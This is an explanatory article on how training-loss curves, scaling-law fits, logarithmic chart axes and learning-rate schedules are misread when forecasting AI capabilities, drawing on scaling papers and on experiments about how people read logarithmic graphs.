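# Common misreadings of training curves and scaling plots in AI capability forecasts

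## How plots of loss, scores and dates become forecasts

A forecast of AI progress gives a date or range of dates by which AI systems will be able to do something they cannot yet do, such as running a large software project for months without help or replacing a good research scientist. Nobody has a theory that yields such dates directly, so forecasters work from plots, mostly of four kinds: a language model's prediction error during training, the same error against the computation used, test scores against model size, and test scores or task lengths over time. Inferring a date from any of these takes several steps, and a mistake at one step can shift the answer by years.

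### Next-token prediction and loss

A large language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the model that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

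Loss measures how well a model predicts each token from the ones before it. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes how to calculate it: take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, then average the results. Suppose the text is "the kettle boiled over". After "the", the model gives "kettle" a probability of 1/8; it then gives "boiled" 1/4 and "over" 1/2. The negative logarithms are 2.08, 1.39 and 0.69, and their average, 1.39, is the loss, also called log-perplexity. Its exponential, here 4, is the perplexity, which means the model was on average as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave "kettle" 1/4 and the other tokens the same probabilities as before would have a loss of 1.16.

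With logarithms to base 2, the same three probabilities give 3, 2 and 1 bits, for a total of six. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains that this total is the fewest bits needed to store the text so that anyone with the same model could recover it exactly. Prediction and compression are therefore the same task, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues from this equivalence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should adopt loss as a common yardstick.

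Two losses are comparable only on the same text and in the same units. In the kettle example, six bits over three tokens is two bits per token. Another model might split the same text into two longer tokens and also need six bits. Its loss would be three bits per token and its perplexity 8, even though it compresses the text equally well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a similar concern about OpenAI's figures, since the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

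Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Post-training makes the model useful to people, first with examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for answers or finished tasks that meet some standard. Pretraining loss does not measure the effect of either step. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also points out that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage.

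### Compute and the scaling formula

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model or to generate its answers. Training compute is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gets the six by counting operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, thus needed about 5.9 × 10^23 operations.

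Published scaling laws go back at least to 2017, and the 2020 paper worked them out in detail for language models. Its authors trained models of very different sizes and found that loss followed a power law in parameters, in data and in compute, each over several orders of magnitude. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95, provided data and training time were not the bottleneck. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 more models and disagreed with the earlier paper about how to split a budget between parameters and data. They also proposed the formula that has since become standard:

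loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the irreducible loss, which scaling cannot remove because text is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect predictor could not know whether "the kettle boiled" continues with "over" or "dry". The second term is the penalty for a model of finite size, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the penalty for training on only D tokens and for a limited number of steps. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants to their training runs and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

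Two real models, Gopher and Chinchilla, illustrate the formula. Chinchilla had the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier and larger model.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss slightly relative to Gopher's, but its additional training data lowers it by much more, so its loss is about 0.06 lower overall. Most of either model's loss is E, and the two models differ only in the remainder, which is no more than a third of a unit. Even with this small gap in loss, Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven points above Gopher.

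These constants are less certain than their reported precision implies. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the reported fit. E in particular can't be observed directly and is only estimated by the fitting procedure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list this unknown floor among four difficulties with loss that Pachocki acknowledges.

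### What a straight line means

On linear axes, a straight line means that each equal step along the horizontal axis changes the height by the same amount. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plot the loss of OpenAI's models against date in this way and fit two straight segments. Loss falls by about 0.022 a year up to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. These slopes mean that the models' typical probability for the correct token rose by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 17 percent a year in the second.

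A semi-log plot has one logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications. If the vertical axis is logarithmic and the horizontal axis is time, a straight line means exponential growth, with the quantity multiplying by the same factor every year. For example, METR's time horizon is how long humans take to complete tasks that a model is estimated to solve half the time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, takes the logarithm of this time horizon because doing so makes the trend roughly straight. If the horizontal axis is logarithmic instead, as in many plots of test score against compute, a straight line means that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points.

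On a plot with two logarithmic axes, a straight line represents a power law, in which multiplying one quantity by ten multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for compute, 0.050, means that each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a straight line on such a plot only after one subtracts E, the loss floor. Otherwise, the line bends as it nears that floor.

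### From money to a date

To make a complete forecast, a forecaster first estimates how much developers will spend and how much compute that will buy. The next steps are to estimate what loss that compute will reach, what test scores go with that loss, and which score amounts to an ability that matters outside the test. Each estimate also needs a date. The steps rely on different plots, and any one of them can be wrong even if the others are right.

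Forecasters derive the link from money to compute from plots of spending, chip prices or training compute against date, usually with a logarithmic vertical axis. The link holds as long as investors keep paying and hardware keeps getting cheaper. A forecast could also be wrong, even with a correct pretraining formula, if developers buy the expected compute but use it for post-training or for serving customers.

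The scaling formula predicts loss from compute, but Gopher and Chinchilla show its weakness, since they had the same compute budget and reached different losses. A fitted curve describes one way of training, and better data or methods move the curve. This makes plots of loss against date hard to interpret. Raschka welcomed OpenAI's chart as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued, but would still like to see it with training operations on the x-axis. Without them, a reader cannot tell how much of a fall in loss came from more compute and how much from using compute better.

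The next step is to relate loss to scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. There is good evidence that models with lower loss score higher. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) reports that models' average benchmark scores rose almost linearly with how well they compressed text. According to Epoch AI, a typical benchmark lasts only one to three years before top scores approach the maximum, so the group combines many overlapping benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

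That relation changes over time, however. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, predicted the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their release dates and the losses of their base models. Together, these accounted for 90 percent of the variation. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the rate at which the best open models improved over the period. In a starker case, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A forecaster who took flat loss to mean flat ability would have missed most of the improvement over those years.

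Averages also don't show when a particular ability will appear, which is what forecasters most want to know. The scaling formula has no term for this. Mowshowitz quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark on OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which level of loss.

Test scores don't directly measure usefulness, and a small gain in score can make a large practical difference. In January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison described GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 as only incrementally better than their predecessors, but good enough to have crossed an invisible line beyond which many harder coding problems opened up. A model can also do well on exam questions but badly on the messier work the exam was supposed to represent. A benchmark plot doesn't show what score makes a model useful, so forecasters have to choose that threshold themselves.

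A forecast can get the date wrong even if everything else in it is right. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to climb about 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning came into use. A forecaster who correctly identified the score at which an ability would appear, but extended the 2022–2024 trend to reach it, would have predicted a year that was too late.

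If a forecaster gives each of five links in a forecast an 80 percent chance of holding, and treats them as independent, the chance that all five hold is 33 percent. In practice, some failures cancel each other out. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as showing that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that post-training supplied nearly all the progress. A forecast that expected steady gains from pretraining could have been about right overall, even if its assumption about pretraining was wrong.

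Many forecasts skip links. Forecasters who extend a line of scores against dates leave out money, compute and loss. They avoid three uncertain conversions, but they can't see from the line when one of those inputs changes. Lawmakers have taken a different shortcut, going directly from training inputs to abilities. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) observes that efforts to regulate the most advanced models largely assume that scaling up pretraining is the path to greater capability.

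### Too fast, too slow, and what to blame

A forecast is too fast if it dates an ability before it arrives, and too slow if it dates it after. For example, someone who predicted in 2022 that a given mathematical feat would come in 2035 was too slow by nine years if it came in 2026. If the ability has not arrived and the forecast date has not passed, it is too early to judge the forecast.

Misread plots and wrong forecasts circulate at the same time, so it is easy to blame a misreading for a forecast it didn't influence. Under a strict test, a misreading counts as having influenced a forecast only if the forecaster cited the plot or the reading. Suppose two people predicted in early 2025 that progress was about to stall, one citing a flat loss curve and the other a general distrust of technology companies. Both underestimated progress, but the test attributes only the first person's error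 to misreading the curve. The test will miss real cases because people don't always write down what persuaded them, but a looser one would let almost any misreading explain almost any wrong forecast.

A misreading can also push a forecast in the opposite direction from its final error. A forecaster may misread a plot and move the predicted date two years earlier, but also underrate post-training and move it five years later, so the final date is too late.

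## Logarithmic axes: what they show and how people read them

Training budgets have grown so fast that a linear axis that fits the newest model would squeeze all the earlier ones into a corner. Most charts of AI progress therefore have at least one logarithmic axis. Some people look at a straight line on such a chart and forecast steady progress, while others look at the same line and forecast that progress will become ruinously expensive. Experiments also show that many readers, including scientists, misread the plotted values themselves.

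### Equal gains at multiplying cost

When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it published a chart of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for elite high-school students. The chart's compute axes were logarithmic, and accuracy rose roughly in a straight line both as OpenAI used more compute for training and as the model used more compute to answer. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that these straight lines show severe diminishing returns.

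Suppose a model scores 40 percent when each answer costs $1, and every tenfold increase in spending adds ten points. It then scores 50 percent at $10, 60 percent at $100 and 70 percent at $1,000. These four points lie on a straight line if the cost axis is logarithmic. But the first ten-point gain costs an extra $9 and the last one an extra $900. Doubling spending from $1,000 to $2,000 adds only about three points.

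Cost in this example grows exponentially with the score. Computer scientists usually take such growth as a sign that a problem is intractable, or at least intractable by the method in use. Ord adds that it is typical of brute force, in which a program tries every possible solution one by one.

Ord makes a similar point about the power-law charts of loss in the 2020 scaling paper by Kaplan and colleagues. Both axes are logarithmic, and each line runs from one corner of the plot to the opposite corner. The lines look steep only because each axis covers just the range of the data. In the compute chart, the horizontal axis covers many orders of magnitude and the vertical axis covers about half of one.

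The exponent gives the true rate. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, then halving the loss means multiplying compute by some number m for which

m^−0.05 = 1/2, so m = 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 = 1,048,576.

The chart shows the same thing, with loss falling from 6 to 3 as compute rises a millionfold. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. This polynomial grows more slowly than an exponential, but the polynomials that computer scientists regard as tractable rarely have powers above three.

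### What the loss floor does to the millionfold figure

The figure of a million assumes that loss can fall to zero. In Hoffmann and colleagues' later formula, loss cannot fall below 1.69. Half of Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 is 0.97, so no amount of compute would be enough to halve it. Relatedly, Ord noticed that Hoffmann and colleagues' curve of loss against compute bends when both axes are logarithmic, so improvements take even more compute than a power law implies.

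The floor alone could produce that bend, however, and only the loss above it, the reducible loss, can be improved. If a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and data, the size penalty and the data penalty fall at the same rate. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, both penalties are proportional to compute raised to the power −(0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28), or about −0.154. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes about 90 times as much compute (2^(1/0.154)).

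Halving can therefore take 90 times the compute, a million times or an infinite amount, depending on what is halved. The figure of 90 is only as reliable as the fitted floor, which other researchers dispute, and a lower floor would raise the figure. Still, it is a better guide than the million to how quickly developers can remove the errors a model can avoid.

By Ord's figures, GPT-3 took about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Under the 2020 power law, each step would lower the loss by only about 19 percent. Neither the increase in compute nor the drop in loss measures how much more useful the models became. Ord agrees that each step produced a very perceptible leap, but thinks anyone would hope for a perceptible improvement after putting in 70 times the resources.

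Small differences in loss can matter because they add up over a text. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 0.06 per token lower than Gopher's, which makes it several hundred times more likely to produce exactly the right text over a paragraph of 100 tokens.

### When log compute behaves like a calendar

Ord's arithmetic concerns progress per unit of resources. Forecasting a date also requires accounting for growth in those resources, which has been exponential. Ord cites estimates from Epoch AI that training compute has risen about fourfold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three a year. Together, these trends raise effective compute about twelvefold a year.

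A quantity that grows by the same factor every year moves the same distance along a logarithmic axis every year. While compute grows this way, distance along its log axis is roughly proportional to time, so a trend that is straight against log compute is also roughly straight against time. A millionfold increase in compute takes about ten years at fourfold growth a year and about five and a half at twelvefold. At the twelvefold rate, a 90-fold increase takes less than two years.

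Ord accepts that progress over time has been impressive, and gives several reasons why developers might rationally keep paying: the largest training runs started out small relative to what a big company could afford, profits may grow much faster than test scores, and AI may eventually help find better algorithms. He is less impressed by the efficiency gains so far, because they don't change the shape of the curve. He argues that if a gain needed exponentially more compute before, it still does, only from a starting point three times lower. That is right about any one year, but a starting point that drops threefold every year offsets the exponential growth in the compute required for as long as it keeps dropping.

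The price of running models has fallen faster still. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) worked out the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. They estimate that the price of a fixed score falls about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. At 13-fold a year, a result that costs a thousand times too much today would be affordable in about two years and eight months.

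Estimates of this rate vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists earlier ones, including yearly falls of 3.2-fold for AIME problems, 24.5-fold for another mathematics benchmark, and 10- to 1,000-fold depending on the level of performance. At 3.2-fold a year, the same thousandfold reduction would take almost six years. Economist Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies use investors' money to sell at a loss, so part of the fall in prices may reflect subsidy rather than lower costs.

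A falling price for an old score also doesn't mean that models will soon reach the next one. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* explains that reasoning models become more accurate as one spends more on running them, while the price of any given level of accuracy falls quickly. The first model to reach a new score may do so at an enormous price, so a forecast of when the ability will be widely used has to add the time it takes for that price to fall.

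Roodman and Bye found that the price of achieving a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition removes it. Anyone who extends the early rate will underestimate later prices.

The calendar reply holds only while spending and efficiency both keep multiplying. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. It put the current growth in that spending at fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Three more years at fourfold would take Anthropic to about $2.6 trillion a year, more than any company has ever spent on anything. If training compute levelled off while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective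 compute would advance along the logarithmic axis at about 44 percent of its earlier speed, and a forecast that extended the old line would overestimate the pace of progress.

Until that happens, people who read diminishing returns as an approaching stall will tend to forecast progress that is too slow. Investors and planners with a fixed budget may make the opposite mistake, seeing a straight line and expecting each additional dollar to bring the same gain.

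### A threshold that comes from the axis

A logarithmic horizontal axis can also make steady improvement look sudden. The economist Gary Smith demonstrated this in *A Graph Can Tell a Story*, an article for the website Mind Matters. He was responding to a paper in which 16 researchers reported emergent abilities, meaning abilities absent in smaller language models and present in larger ones. Many of the paper's charts stay almost flat as models grow and then rise sharply.

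Smith assumed that Y = 25 + 0.3X, where Y is accuracy in percent and X is the number of parameters in billions. Each additional billion parameters adds 0.3 percentage points, with no threshold. The rows below are equally spaced on a logarithmic axis.

| Parameters (billions) | Accuracy (percent) | Gain over the row above (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.03 | – |
| 1 | 25.3 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 28 | 2.7 |
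| 100 | 55 | 27 |

With the number of parameters on a logarithmic axis, the line stays near the bottom of the chart and then rises steeply, because each step to the right adds ten times as many parameters as the step before. Readers objected that the formula passes 100 percent, which it does at 250 billion parameters. In *An Illusion of Emergence, Part 2*, Smith replaced it with a curve that stays below 100 percent and has diminishing returns throughout. This curve also seems to rise suddenly on a logarithmic axis, at around 10 billion parameters.

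Smith does not know whether real models follow either formula, so the examples show only that an axis can make a curve look as if it has a threshold. Whether this happened in the emergence charts depends on the data and on how researchers scored the tests.

Smith also says that the large models' scores could be predicted perfectly from the small models' scores, which is true only if the scores contain no noise. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions, and a forecaster knows the 25 percent baseline and the score of one model with 10 billion parameters. That model's true score is 28 percent, but chance could easily put the measured score anywhere from 25.2 to 30.8 percent. Extending a straight line from there to 200 billion parameters gives anything from about 29 percent to a perfect score, while the true score at that size is 85 percent. More questions or more models would narrow the range, but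 the early part of the curve contains little information about the rest.

The jump is also real for someone who thinks in dates. If developers quadruple the size of their models every year, starting from 2.5 billion parameters, Smith's formula gives scores of 26, 28, 37 and 73 percent in successive years. People following the field would see two years of small gains and then a large one. A forecaster who extrapolated from the small gains would predict too little progress. In this case the logarithmic chart gives a better impression of what is coming than the ordinary one, because model size grows by the same factor each year and equal distances on the logarithmic axis therefore represent equal periods of time. Log compute can stand in for time for the same reason.

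### Exponential growth on ordinary axes

All of this assumes that readers take the right values from the chart. Psychologists have studied how people misjudge exponential growth since at least 1975, when Wagenaar and Sagaria published an early paper on the subject. People usually underestimate such growth, an error that later work, including a 2009 paper on household finance by Stango and Zinman, calls exponential growth bias.

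The error can be large. If a quantity triples every year and now stands at 1, it stood at a third last year. A person who expects the same absolute increase each year will predict 3 in three years' time, but the correct answer is 27.

*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) tested the bias on 122 volunteers in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Each person saw 20 charts of the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and estimated the number of cases on day 30. The researchers varied whether the vertical axis was linear or logarithmic and whether it ended at 1,000 or 10,000 cases.

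People underestimated most when the axis was linear and ended at 10,000, which made the early growth look almost flat. They did better with logarithmic axes, and their estimates were close to correct for the slowest of the five epidemics, which grew by an average of 31 percent a day. Hutzler and colleagues had explained logarithmic axes to everyone beforehand, but readers of a newspaper or a company's blog post may not get an explanation.

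In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots, so their experiment is the closest to the charts that AI forecasters use. Participants extended linear trends accurately but consistently underestimated exponential ones when the points were noisy. A logarithmic axis and knowledge of mathematics each reduced the bias.

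### Reading values from a logarithmic axis

Logarithmic axes do much worse when people have to describe what has already happened. In April 2020, Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed 2,074 US residents a chart of total COVID-19 deaths in the country, randomly assigning each person a linear or a logarithmic axis (*The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, 2020). They then asked whether deaths had increased more from 31 March to 6 April or from 6 to 12 April.

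*The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* reports that 84 percent of the linear group answered correctly, against 41 percent of the logarithmic group. For a similar question about an imaginary infection, the paper's regression results imply that about 92 percent of the linear group answered correctly, but only about 10 percent of the logarithmic group. The logarithmic group would have done far better by guessing. Most of them probably saw the curve flatten and concluded that fewer people were dying, when a flattening curve on that axis means only that the percentage growth has slowed. Both groups were about equally confident.

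These questions favour a linear axis because they ask about absolute increases. One reader objected that a logarithmic chart might work better for other questions, such as whether a change in behaviour had slowed transmission. The researchers replied that they couldn't rule this out. The objection limits how far the results can be generalised, but it doesn't explain why so many people answered the question they were asked incorrectly.

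Scientists make similar mistakes. *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation* (Menge, MacPherson and colleagues, 2018) reports that 22 percent of the papers published in the journal *Ecology* in 2015 used a logarithmic axis. The researchers also emailed a survey to about 8,000 members of the Ecological Society of America, and nearly 1,000 replied. For one question, the ecologists looked at a graph of rabbit and chipmunk numbers against distance and said which changed more steeply. When the axes were linear, most correctly answered that one population changed faster at short distances and the other at long ones. When both axes were logarithmic, most thought that the rabbit population always changed less steeply.

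Career stage, age, gender and respondents' confidence in their own understanding made no difference. *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!*, Menge's account of the project, reports that a journal rejected an earlier version of the paper partly because a referee misread its logarithmic axes. The referee thought that distances of 1 to 100 metres ran from 10 to 10^100.

The survey covered only charts with two logarithmic axes, the kind researchers use for scaling laws, and not charts with one, such as scores against log compute. The main difficulty with two logarithmic axes is reading slopes. A steeper line means a larger percentage change, which is easy to mistake for a larger absolute change.

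### Why the experiments on prediction disagree

In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) tried to reconcile the conflicting results by giving the same people both kinds of task. They tested 95 students in Vilnius, about half from computer science and half from foreign languages. Each student saw one chart of imaginary COVID-19 cases in three countries, with either a linear or a logarithmic axis.

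| Task | Correct with linear axis | Correct with logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Read the number of cases on one day | 86% | 42% |
| Say when cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Say which country a third one would come to resemble | 60% | 96% |

The students found it harder to describe the past with the logarithmic axis, but easier to see where a trend was going. When they predicted a value for a future day, they guessed too low with the linear axis and too high with the logarithmic one. The computer scientists did no better than the linguists at first. Both groups improved after a short lesson on the axes, and students with more mathematics improved more.

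This explanation does not fit every experiment. Romano and colleagues also asked participants to predict total deaths one week ahead. The linear group's average guess was 63,429 and the logarithmic group's was 71,250, both above the actual 54,256. The researchers suggest that the logarithmic axis led people to guess higher because it extended to higher numbers. The percentage growth of US deaths was also already falling, which probably contributed. A logarithmic axis makes exponential growth easy to predict because the reader only has to extend a straight line, but it loses that advantage when percentage growth falls.

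Ryan and Evers (2021), in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, ran two more tests of prediction. In one, 266 people predicted cases in four real countries up to ten days ahead. In the other, 403 people did the same for an imaginary country where growth was exponential. The logarithmic axis increased the average error in both, but only in an analysis they chose after seeing the data. Their preregistered tests showed no significant effect. They argue that those tests had too little statistical power and included obvious outliers. That is plausible, but the results are still weak evidence against logarithmic axes.

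Their data are more convincing on the general bias toward underestimation. Across both kinds of axis, 77 percent of predictions were too low for the real countries and 72 percent for the imaginary one. The logarithmic axis raised the share of overestimates for the real countries but lowered it for the imaginary one, so its effect on the direction of error is unclear.

The choice of axis affects people's opinions less than their understanding. People in Romano and colleagues' logarithmic group were slightly less worried about the health crisis, even though they predicted more deaths. In *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support*, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) showed 2,500 Canadians a linear chart, a logarithmic chart or no chart, and found essentially the same support for staying at home and expectations about returning to work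 in all three groups. More than half of the participants gave staying at home the highest possible rating, which left little room for a chart to change their minds. The study did not test whether participants understood the charts.

### From epidemics to AI charts

A search found no similar experiment with AI charts. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another case where people expect linear change and get exponential change, but this rests on analogy. AI progress differs from an epidemic in ways that could matter. It happens over years, the charts often have only a dozen or so points, and many of their readers work with logarithms every day. The ecologists' results are a reason not to rely too much on readers' familiarity with logarithms.

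If the bias carries over, the general public will underestimate the growth of any AI measure that rises exponentially, especially when a chart has a linear vertical axis and the recent past looks flat. A logarithmic vertical axis should make the trend easier to see, as in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), where an exponential fit appears as a straight line. But it will probably lead readers to misjudge individual values. A point halfway between 1 hour and 10 hours on such an axis stands for about 3.2 hours, but a reader who treats the axis as linear will take it for 5.5 and overestimate current systems' capabilities. Many of the Vilnius students made this mistake, reading 500 cases where the chart showed 300.

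Professional forecasters are less likely to misread a tick mark, but a logarithmic scale can still distort their answers. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) examined forecasts in which people assigned probabilities to a range of outcomes. Forecasts made on a logarithmic scale looked reasonable on that scale, but after conversion to ordinary numbers they had a long tail of very high values, which grew as people forecast further ahead. Forecasts made on an ordinary scale had hardly any such skew.

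For AI, the direction of this error would depend on the question. Someone who uses a logarithmic scale to estimate how much compute a company will have in 2030 may give too much weight to enormous numbers and predict growth that is too fast. If they use the same scale to estimate the number of years until an ability arrives, they may give too much weight to very distant dates and predict progress that is too slow.

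Readers can read a logarithmic axis correctly and still misunderstand what it measures. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* takes a trend of doubling every seven months and concludes that AI systems become over three times more capable each year, which would make them about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. The multiplication is correct, but it applies to the quantity on the axis, and there is no agreed sense in which one system is 5,000 times as capable as another. The paper cautions that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks. A reader who remembers only the multiple could easily expect practical abilities too soon.

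## Training experiments: learning-rate schedules and scaling-law fits

Choices about how to train a model can shift its loss by more than the 0.06 that separates Chinchilla from Gopher, but loss curves and scaling plots rarely show these choices. The learning rate causes the most confusion because it changes during a run, and those changes affect the loss.

### Warmup, decay and the late drop in loss

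During pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's parameters after each batch of text. Each adjustment is called a step, and the learning rate sets its size. A learning-rate schedule usually starts with warmup, in which the rate climbs from near zero to its peak, because large early steps can destabilise an untrained model. Kaplan and colleagues warmed up their models for 3,000 steps.

After warmup, the rate has to come down. The most common plan is cosine decay, in which the rate follows half a wave from its peak to a low final value. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) gives the formula:

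rate at step t = min + ½ × (max − min) × (1 + cos(πt/T))

T is the planned length of the run, so the developer has to choose it before starting, and it affects the learning rate at every step. A warmup-stable-decay schedule largely removes this constraint. The developer holds the rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only in a short final stretch, which can begin whenever someone needs a finished model.

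Loss falls quickly as the learning rate decays. *Survey of Optimizers* explains this by comparing training to travelling down a river valley, where height represents loss. The direction of each update is partly noise because it is based on a small sample of text. Large updates move the model along the valley, but the noise also throws it from side to side up the steep walls, which raises its loss. When the rate falls, the sideways movement dies down and the model settles near the valley floor, so its loss drops even though it has moved only a little further downstream.

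### An early checkpoint is not a short run

Suppose a developer plans a cosine run of 100 billion tokens that ends at a learning rate of zero, and saves a checkpoint (a copy of the model partway through training) after 25 billion. The rate at that point is ½(1 + cos(π/4)), or about 85 percent of its peak. A separate run planned for 25 billion tokens would use the same amount of text and compute but finish with a lower loss, because its rate would have fallen to zero. The checkpoint's loss is therefore higher than what the developer could have achieved with the same amount of data and compute.

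This can mislead a forecaster in either direction. Someone who sees only the checkpoint may think the run is going badly and expect too little from it. Someone who compares the checkpoint with the finished model will overestimate how much more data helps. Suppose a model trained on 100 billion tokens finishes with a loss of 2.75, its checkpoint at 25 billion tokens has a loss of 3.00, and a model that finished training at 25 billion tokens would have a loss of 2.90. Quadrupling the data lowers the loss by 0.15, but comparing the checkpoint with the finished model suggests 0.25, and a forecast that extrapolates from the larger figure will predict progress that is too fast.

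*ZEMA* (2026), which presents a new training method, warns readers about its early checkpoints. Its runs last 3.2 billion tokens, and at 0.4 billion the learning rate is still about 96 percent of its peak. The paper says that comparing two methods at the same checkpoint remains fair because both follow the same schedule. The comparison is fair at that checkpoint, but the methods may rank differently by the end of training.

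Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested eleven optimizers, the rules that turn each batch of text into parameter updates, on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The loss curves of different optimizers sometimes crossed several times as the learning rate decayed. Similarly, Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that a model trained with the AdamW optimizer overtook one trained with the older Adam only about 80 percent of the way through the cosine schedule, then finished clearly ahead.

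Some mid-run comparisons still hold after the learning rate decays. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) compared warmup lengths on a 100-million-parameter model, before and after lowering the learning rate. The ranking mostly stayed the same, and where it changed, longer warmups moved up. Mid-run comparisons can therefore be reliable for some training choices but not others, and only completed runs can establish which.

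Averaging the parameters of several checkpoints can also recover some of the hidden quality without lowering the learning rate, because it cancels much of the sideways noise. In a speech-recognition experiment, *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) found that averaged checkpoints performed much like a run whose rate had decayed faster. Averaging added little once the rate had fallen, which supports the idea that both methods remove the same noise.

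### Mistaking the final drop for a trend

An observer who doesn't know that a run uses a warmup-stable-decay schedule may make the opposite mistake and take the late drop in loss for a breakthrough. Suppose the loss is 2.60 after 60,000 steps and 2.56 after 80,000. The developer then lowers the learning rate to zero over the last 20,000 steps, and the loss falls to 2.46.

The observer could also extend the new slope and predict a loss of 1.96 after another 100,000 steps, but this would greatly overestimate the progress. To train further, the developer must return to a higher learning rate, which brings back the noise and reverses some of the drop in loss. Even if the earlier, slower progress continued without weakening, a run of 200,000 steps with the same final decay would reach only about 2.26.

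Warmup-stable-decay is now a practical choice for large training programmes. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers chose it for their language models because their token budget might change and they wanted to compare checkpoints at several scales. In their test with a smaller model, a run of about 100,000 steps with a 20,000-step decay reached a lower final loss than cosine decay. A developer can compare training lengths fairly from one long run by branching off at several points and fully decaying the learning rate on each branch. *Survey of Optimizers* notes that the best peak learning rate may depend on the final token budget, so even this method doesn't make runs of different lengths perfectly comparable.

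### How an exponent made models too large

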